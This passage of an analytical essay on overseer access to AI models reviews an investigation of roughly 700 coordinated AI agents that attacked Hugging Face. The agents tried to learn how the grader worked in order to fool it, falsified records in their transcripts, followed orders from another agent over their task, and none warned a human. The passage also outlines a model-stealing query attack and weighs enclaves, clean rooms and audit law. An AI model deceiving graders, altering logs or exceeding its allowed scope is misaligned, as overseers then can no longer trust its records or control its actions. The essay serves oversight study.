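OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, asked for more, and received about 200 others before they left. The complete record of the message board arrived late on the last day. The investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how much was missing.

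On the second visit, the investigators found a way to measure how much of the activity their roughly 285 transcripts covered. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and found the writers of six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

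OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, it searched more simply for any agent that had touched the message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, including some the investigators already had. This time the investigators could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the combined set, though six matches were less direct. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4.7%, so the sample just about supports their estimate that they had the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. Parts of some transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

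The additional transcripts changed the investigators' account of what had happened, as well as their figures. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. They had seen the word "PHASEONE" repeatedly in the messages and thought it was a stage in some joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also discovered that agents had altered some of the transcripts, something an earlier search for deception had missed.

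There is no sign that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone, and its staff were still working out what had happened. But a report based on those transcripts would have left out two of the most important findings. The sampling test is useful in other cases too, because overseers can use it to learn how much is missing without anyone having to read everything. A director could understand "we have seen about 30% of the relevant activity" and refuse to treat the investigation as finished.

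### What each finding required

| Question | Evidence needed to answer it | What a summary could then tell a board |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents joined the attack? | Transcripts | The number |
| Why did they attack? | Raw reasoning | The motive, if the writer had judged it correctly |
| Did they alter their records? | Nearly complete transcripts, and ideally a separate log | What investigators found, with a warning about what they might have missed |
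| Where did the behaviour come from? | Training records | The trend during training |
| What would the model do in other situations? | The model | Very little, since no outsider could test it |

The number of attackers is the simplest case. OpenAI's report did not give the number, although the company confirmed METR's figure of roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figure is harmless to share and matters a great deal, because roughly 700 separately launched agents joining an attack is a different problem from one agent misbehaving. A board needs only the figure, though somebody had to analyse the logs to produce it.

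The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The investigators found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But the agents' reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the answers alone would have earned full marks.

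OpenAI's version has some support in the logs. The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. The difference in emphasis still matters to a board, because hiding the answers might stop agents that wanted them but would not stop agents that already had them and wanted to deceive the grader.

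No agent warned a human. The investigators searched the agents' raw chains of thought and found that only three to six had considered doing so, although many had written that the attack was outside their task. A log of actions would not have shown what the agents had considered.

#### Records that the agents altered

The investigators found that agents had falsified the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. These transcripts showed one command or result when something else had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out more skilful alterations, which would be harder to detect.

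This appears to conflict with OpenAI's report, which states that OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate these records but none that affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The investigators found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and guessed that a scoring model would have read the same kind of transcript. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. The investigators could not resolve this because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

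This gives overseers a new reason to doubt the third premise. Earlier doubts about relying on reports concerned people who might lie, or select or overlook evidence. Here the agents under investigation had written false entries into the evidence itself. Original logs are safer to rely on than a summary only if the agents can't change the logs. Checking that would require comparing the logs with a record the agents couldn't reach, and the investigators had no direct access to the infrastructure where such a record might exist.

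#### What training had rewarded

The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose. According to a note in their report, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, to protect intellectual property. One OpenAI researcher told them the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another. Following this up was outside the investigation's scope.

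OpenAI itself provided some of the missing information. It had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When staff reviewed the model's reasoning from earlier in training, they found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had increased. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious ones, such as those sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded these behaviours.

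These are the facts an overseer would want, and they support the second premise because they reveal little about how to train a competing model. But outsiders have to take them on trust. One of OpenAI's graphs covers only "some part of training" for one run, so a reader can't tell how the rest would look. To check the trend, an auditor would need samples of reasoning from throughout the training and the definition of cheating OpenAI used in its count.

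OpenAI also compared results from many models and found that none had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, which the transcripts alone could not show. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An oversight board could use that summary directly by having tasks that no model has solved removed before a long test.

#### What nobody outside could test

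OpenAI called the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Testing that explanation would require putting the model in other situations, much as AISI later did when it replayed Claude Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project. The investigators could not do this because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model after the incident. The company said its own researchers could not use it either.

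OpenAI reported from preliminary experiments that models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses in its products. Restricting access to a model that had just attacked another company was reasonable, but it left this important claim unchecked. An outside evaluator could check it only by running a model with and without those protections.

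### Using AI to read the logs

Even with all 1,300 transcripts, the investigators could read only a small part of them because many ran to millions of tokens. If the average transcript were three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one. Reading all of them would take about a century of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI supplied the credits and raised the investigators' rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Without this help, six days would have been far too little time. Logs may be of little use to overseers who don't also have the computing power to analyse them.

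The arrangement had a weakness, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators warned that relying on AI could weaken their work, Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. They caught one analysis agent leaving out a large amount of data and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that a disguised attempt to change Hugging Face's code was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the AI had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

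These problems matter most for the claims about motive, which rest much more heavily on the AI's interpretation than the message counts and the sampling test do. The investigators could check the counts and the test against the records, and OpenAI repeated part of that work. Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), reports Greenblatt's main conclusion that there are not yet good ways to understand or oversee what large groups of AI agents are doing and why. If that is right, OpenAI's own staff have the same problem, despite having much more access.

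### The limits and OpenAI's reasons for them

The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 raw quotations from the models' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased many of the rest and marked where they were unsure what the model had meant. They left out at least one passage, about whether an agent thought its method of falsifying records would fool the scorer, because it was not among the 30 and they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it.

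Thirty quotations were still far more than OpenAI itself published. Its report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models, as Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Forlini noted that the report also left out the prompt and the messages agents sent one another. The investigators published many of those messages and described what the instructions required, so outside access gave the public evidence that OpenAI had left out of its own report.

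OpenAI gave several other reasons for limiting the work:

- It began the period under investigation on 26 June, when a model first gained administrator access to the internal system, and ended it on 13 July, after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.
- It said in early August that collecting a fuller set of transcripts would take substantial extra time.
- It said that it could not recover the exact time of each action within the time and computing power available.

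The second reason was fair while staff were still investigating, but the delay was short. OpenAI provided a nearly complete set on 15 August, 12 days after the investigators had proposed a broader one. The set OpenAI provided was narrower than their original request, but it was enough to change the report substantially.

The closing date is harder to defend, because it excludes events that affect how far anyone can trust the investigators' evidence. On 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face attack, which explains why an investigation of that attack might exclude it. But the investigators' copy of the message board dated from 20 July, after agents had gained control that would probably have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators thought significant tampering unlikely but could not rule it out,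 partly because they had no transcripts from 19 July.

Those events may also matter more to future decisions. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI says this model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Even so, a board deciding whether to release Astra would have good reason to ask more about this model than about a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

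### A precedent, and what it left out

Wijk and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had set "a strong precedent" for independent investigations. It brought outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, invited them back twice, and answered their questions openly. No other account suggests that OpenAI was required to do this. The value of the precedent depends on whether other companies also invite investigators back. If this investigation had ended after the planned two days, the investigators would have missed the altered records and most of what they learned about how the agents organised themselves.

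The investigators also admitted that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive findings. After feedback from OpenAI, they had corrected errors and also changed the report's emphasis and tone. This suggests that any slant in the published version is more likely to favour OpenAI than to disadvantage it, but it doesn't show that any finding is wrong.

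Mowshowitz found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's, but argued that what happened at the company to cause the incident also matters. OpenAI's report disappointed him on this point because it contained little reflection on decision-making or safety culture. The outside investigators could not supply what was missing because their scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned fixes.

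A need for secrecy does not explain that omission well. An investigator would need emails, meeting notes and interviews to find out why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or who approved the restart on 7 July and what they knew. Those would reveal much less about how OpenAI builds its models than the 1,300 transcripts it agreed to share. OpenAI's board could demand the emails, notes and interviews without special access to the models. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

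## Ways to give access without handing over the assets

The outside investigators at OpenAI read transcripts full of attack methods and private reasoning, but they left without a copy of any model. "Access" to a sensitive asset can mean using it, inspecting it or possessing a copy, and these differ greatly in what an overseer can learn and what a company can lose. The separation claim describes the investigators' position poorly because it divides overseers only into those who have access and those who don't.

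### Using, inspecting and possessing

Overseers with black-box access can use a model. They can inspect it if they have access to its internals or training code, for instance to measure its activations or read the code that calculates its rewards. They possess it if they have a copy that they can run without the company's permission.

Most of the harm from stolen weights comes from someone possessing them. A company can end use or inspection by closing an account, but it can't end possession that way. In the cases described so far, overseers who needed more than metadata had to use a model or inspect something, but none needed to keep the weights. The separation claim is therefore right if it means only that overseers don't need to possess the weights, but wrong, at least for evaluators, if it also means they never need to run or examine the model.

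Tlaie and Farrell describe what they call "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model, including one that reads its internals, but cannot copy the parameters. The evaluator can also train the model further, with the altered version staying on the company's computers. The categories can overlap, though. Kembery and colleagues note that someone with access to one component of a model may be able to work out another.

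Letting an overseer inspect some assets is almost the same as handing them over. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights by looking at them, but an algorithmic secret may fit into a sentence, and an expert who understands it will remember it. Locked rooms don't protect such secrets much, so the company has to limit what the overseer reads to the part that bears on the question, such as the few lines of code that determine which text a grader receives.

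### Interfaces, visits, clean rooms and deputies

The simplest arrangement is a restricted interface. The evaluator sends a request to a program on the company's computers, which checks that the request is allowed, runs it and returns the answer. The company can give the evaluator things that customers don't get, such as the probability the model assigns to each word or a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It can also cap the number of requests. But the evaluator has to trust the company to connect the right model, and the company can read the evaluator's questions as they arrive. The company also has to trust the evaluator to guard its password. Tlaie and Farrell's list of threats includes an evaluator who accidentally posts an access key in public.

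Companies can instead invite evaluators to work on their premises. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this because the model never leaves the company's control, but they consider it unfeasible as a general requirement for now. AI has no international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and governments may suspect foreign evaluators of spying. In the meantime, Tlaie and Farrell suggest voluntary visits. During a visit, evaluators can question the people who built the model and follow up on surprises, and the information that can leak is mainly what they remember. However, they depend on the company's machines and have little time, as the investigators found during their six days at OpenAI.

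A clean room is a more controlled version of the same idea, borrowed from company mergers, where each side must examine the other's secrets before the deal is certain. Gomez and colleagues outline a version in which an auditor works on a virtual desktop in a separate network that can reach only approved interfaces. The clipboard, external drives and screen capture are disabled. Access ends on a fixed date, queries are limited, and software logs everything the auditor does. To see the most sensitive material, such as the encryption keys that protect the weights, the auditor has to go to a secure room at the company's headquarters. OpenAI used time and rate limits when it let Apollo Research read the hidden chains of thought of its o3 and o4-mini models.

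The logs create a conflict. Gomez and colleagues want them so that the company can detect misuse of its secrets, while Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent the company from observing the tests, because it could use what it saw to prepare its models. A third party could hold the logs and open them only when there is reason to suspect a leak. Both sides would have to trust another organisation, but its job would be narrow.

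A board can also authorise a cleared deputy to inspect what the directors don't see and report a conclusion. Gomez and colleagues would give much of this role to a chief audit executive, an employee who answers to the board and can hire outside specialists. General auditors would read policies and personnel records, and only technical evaluators would enter the clean room. The directors could learn, for example, whether the training code penalised the model's reasoning without reading the code themselves. This exposes the secret to very few people, but the board has to rely heavily on the deputy's judgement.

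| Arrangement | What the overseer learns | What could leak | Whom each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | How the model behaves on chosen tests | Outputs, access keys, clues about the design | The evaluator trusts the company to connect the right model; the company trusts the evaluator's security |
| Work on premises | Behaviour, records and staff explanations | What visitors remember or write down | The evaluator trusts the company's machines; the company trusts the visitors |
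| Clean room | Details of logs, code or internals | What auditors remember | As on premises, plus whoever holds the session logs |
| Cleared deputy | The deputy's conclusion | What the deputy knows | The board and the company both trust the deputy |
| Secure enclave | The agreed result of an agreed test | Whatever the result reveals; flaws in the hardware | Both trust the chip makers and the software; usually also the cloud provider |

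### Tests inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to look into. It is designed to do two things: keep data secret while a program works on it, and prove to outsiders which program is running. *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), explains how a company and an evaluator who don't trust each other can use one:

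1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. Its only special power is to turn the enclave off.
2. As each layer of software loads, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. It signs the fingerprints with a secret key that derives from numbers burned in by the manufacturer.
3. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on. A single changed line would produce a different fingerprint.
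4. The company sends in the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator sends in the test. The chip encrypts everything in memory.
5. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. Either may black out secret passages if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

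A cloud provider can normally read its customers' data or run a different program from the one they asked for. With an enclave, it would need the chip maker's help to do either, unless the hardware or software has a serious flaw.

#### The trial with Google's Gemini

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the main purpose was to keep test questions out of a model's training. A model that has seen the questions can score well without having the ability or good behaviour the test is meant to measure.

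The audit institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with prompts that the industry group MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses, so they could read what the model had written as well as count its failures.

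The trial therefore showed that two organisations would put real secrets into the same enclave. An earlier trial, run in 2024 by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, used a public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public dataset as stand-ins for secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of the total, and agreeing on the computation took most of the rest.

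Trask, Messing and colleagues say the bottleneck in 2026 was also human work, namely legal agreements and code review, but they don't report the hours or money spent. They put the extra computing at under 5%, though that figure comes from NVIDIA, which made the chip, rather than from the trial. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at their first assurance level and $1 million or more at the second. If enclaves add weeks of lawyers' time to each audit, evaluators will probably use them only for tests they badly need to keep secret.

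Several weaknesses in the trial concerned Google's role. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and outsiders could not independently rebuild some of the system software to check its fingerprint. Google owned both the model and the cloud where the enclave ran, and it was the company AVERI was trying to hide its prompts from. Leaking the prompts would still have been much harder than through an ordinary interface, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require.

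The trial was also limited in scale, as it used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such chips for its weights alone. The chips would have to communicate, and an observer might learn something about the model from the timing of their messages. A leak like this, through a physical effect of a computation instead of its output, is called a side channel. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, lists better resistance to side channels among the advances that AI systems still need. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar design in which the fingerprint covers the enclave's base software, so that users can reject a version once someone finds a flaw in it.

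An enclave also does not by itself prove that the company loaded the model its customers use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would confirm the models match, and that could also prove the company ran particular tests at regular intervals during training. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to research private evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

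The more basic limit is that both sides have to approve the test before it runs. This works for a fixed set of questions but much less well for elicitation, because the company has to review new code each time a tester has a new idea. The two sides could approve a flexible set of tools in advance, but the more a tester can do with them, the harder it is for the company to be sure that none of them can extract its secrets.

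### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, each needs to know that the other is destroying real ones, not dummies. But an inspector who measured a warhead closely enough to be certain might learn how to build it. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* describes the task as proving that an item is authentic without disclosing anything about it.

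The older solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from the warhead and passes the data to a computer in a sealed box, which compares them with agreed criteria and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. Both countries have to trust the box, but the host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. Each would like to examine the box alone just before the inspection, but neither can allow the other to do so.

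In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a way to avoid relying on the box. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their protocol the instrument never records the secret, so there is no need for a barrier to hide it.

The inspector fires neutrons at the warhead, and an array of detectors behind it counts those that get through. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the count it would need to reach an agreed total if the warhead were genuine. For example, if the total is 1,000 and 300 neutrons would get through one part of a genuine warhead, the host preloads the detector behind that part with 700. If 900 would get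 through a thinner part, the host preloads the detector there with 100.

| | Preload | Neutrons through a genuine item | Reading | Neutrons through a fake | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector behind the dense part | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Detector behind the thin part | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

For a genuine item, every detector reads about 1,000, so the inspector sees no image of the item. Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the total, which is 32 here. The fake's reading of 1,150 differs from 1,000 by nearly five times that amount, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The host also has to give the preloads the right amount of random variation, or the scatter in the readings could reveal information about the item.

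A dishonest host could preload the detectors to make a fake warhead pass. To prevent this, the host prepares several sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the item under test and which goes behind a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. Detectors rigged to pass a fake will give the wrong reading for the reference warhead. With two sets, one honest and one rigged, a cheating host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round and about a 3% chance of escaping it in all five of five rounds. Cheating can also produce a reading that isn't uniform, which may reveal something about the warhead's design.

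Researchers have since tested the physics. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) showed that detectors without electronics could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that another method, sensitive to an object's isotopes as well as its geometry, is feasible. But the best protocol is not settled even for warheads, according to *Homomorphic inference*.

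#### Why a risk assessment is different

The protocol tests only whether one item matches another. The inspector doesn't need to know anything else, because any mismatch is a reason to object. The comparison requires a genuine warhead, which an inspector can get by picking one at random from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to rely on dummies for its own defence.

Someone judging the risk of a new AI model has no such reference, because no frontier model is known to be safe in the way that a deployed warhead is known to be real. A difference from last year's model isn't a warning sign either, because every new model is meant to be different. There is also no single fixed question to answer. The investigators at OpenAI worked out much of what to look for only as the evidence grew, and they could not have done that with a sealed box with a green light.

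Some narrower questions about AI do have a fixed form and a trusted reference. For example, Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether the model a company deployed is the same one it tested for safety. The tested model is the reference, and the auditor can compare fingerprints of the two sets of weights without seeing either set. The match has to be exact, so a harmless update would fail the check just as a dangerous one would, and someone would then have to find out what had changed. The check would still help boards, because a good test score is of little use if the company deployed a different version, and the score alone can't show whether it did.

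### Leaks through queries

Anyone who can query a model can learn something about how it is built. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a mathematical symmetry, for less than $20 in queries. A language model ends each step by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width. Once an attacker has collected the scores from enough different queries, every new list of scores is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists needed to reach that point is the width, which companies often keep secret. The attack relied on the interface giving out probabilities, which evaluators also ask for at the second of the three access levels described earlier.

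The final layer is a tiny part of a large model, and a thief can't run the model with that layer alone. Copying all the weights through text would be very slow. Suppose a malicious program could hide stolen weights in every character of a model's output, at 1,000 tokens a second and four bytes per token. In 20 eight-hour days it could extract about 2.3 gigabytes, or 0.23% of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. A cap on output is therefore a strong defence against theft of the weights.

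Activations are harder to protect this way because there are so many of them. If a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, then half a million tokens produce 1,000 gigabytes of activations, as much data as the weights. A rival could learn a good deal from them. An evaluator can avoid exporting them by running a probe on the company's computers and taking away only its scores.

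A rival can also imitate a model by training another one on its answers. For a public model, an evaluator adds little to this risk, since any customer can collect answers. The risk is greater with an unreleased model, or one that never refuses, because outsiders can't get its answers otherwise. A company has good reason to keep those outputs in a clean room and limit their number, but much less reason to refuse access altogether, because a limit can allow enough outputs for testing and still far too few for copying.

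### A host that controls the room

All of these arrangements except enclaves leave the company in control of the computers. It could substitute a better-behaved model for the evaluation, train its next model on the evaluator's questions, or respond to requests so slowly that the evaluator runs out of time. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator's secrets, a problem that gets less attention than protecting the company's.

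Evaluators can make substitution risky by recording a fingerprint of the model before testing and comparing it with the released version, or by repeating some tests through an ordinary customer account and looking for differences. Neither check works for a model the company never releases unless someone can take fingerprints inside the company. Evaluators can also ask for a random sample of records instead of a selection, as the investigators at OpenAI did when they estimated how much they were missing. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. The company would then gain less by controlling access.

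These measures would not reliably catch a company determined to deceive, though its employees might still expose it. Brundage and colleagues' fourth assurance level, which is meant to rule out such deception, would require tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and several independent audit teams. Controlled access is more useful against the more common problems of carelessness, selective reporting and overconfidence, because evaluators can find those without assuming that the company is lying.

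### A deputy who is captured or misled

Deputies can come to see things as the company does. The company may pay them, or they may hope to work there, and they spend their days with the people whose work they judge. The board can't easily notice this, because it relies on deputies to report what it doesn't see itself.

The usual protections concern money and careers. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for anyone who moves between auditing and the industry. At their two highest levels of assurance, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. A board can also appoint two deputies who report separately, and have an outsider repeat a small part of their work each year. Managers have less influence over a deputy whom only the board can hire, pay and dismiss, though the directors may be friendly with the managers too.

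Whoever chooses the documents can mislead even an honest deputy. The deputy should therefore have the right to open any file and question any employee, and a duty to tell the board what the company refused to show. Deputies should also report how confident they are in their conclusion and what would change it. A deputy who reports that "the training code did not penalise the model's reasoning" may have read all the code, read a sample, or asked the head of the team, and a director should treat these very differently.

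Deputies are least useful when directors have to weigh the secret itself against something else. A deputy could have told a board how severe the cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 were, but the board would then have had to accept or reject that assessment as a whole. A director who can't follow the mathematics would have had to do the same even after reading it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union has written some of this into law. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from a company that provides a general-purpose AI model. If that information is not enough to assess whether the company is complying with the Act, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent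 experts to carry out the evaluation. Before using either power, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which gives the two sides a chance to agree on something less intrusive.

This rule of escalation fits the separation claim fairly well, because the regulator starts with documents and goes further only if they do not settle the question. But the AI Office does not have to find the documents insufficient first when it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The law therefore normally relies on documents to judge compliance, but not necessarily to judge danger.

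Both articles, and the power to fine companies that refuse, have applied since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's main obligations. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need.

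Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues drew up their three levels of access partly to fill that gap.

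Other parts of the code suggest what the term could cover. For a company's own evaluation teams, adequate access can include activations, probabilities, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They may provide this access through an interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, and they must not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. Evaluators can therefore use the model and inspect some of its reasoning without having the weights.

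The code also supports using deputies. Gomez and colleagues point out that it requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance about how the company manages systemic risk, and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify whether that person is an employee or an outsider, or how much of the model they may see.

These rules are weakest for models that never reach the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before the company places them on the market. Official guidance treats some internal uses as equivalent to a release, but which uses count is unclear. OpenAI never planned to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission might have struggled to demand access to it under Article 92, even if the power had been in force that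 July.
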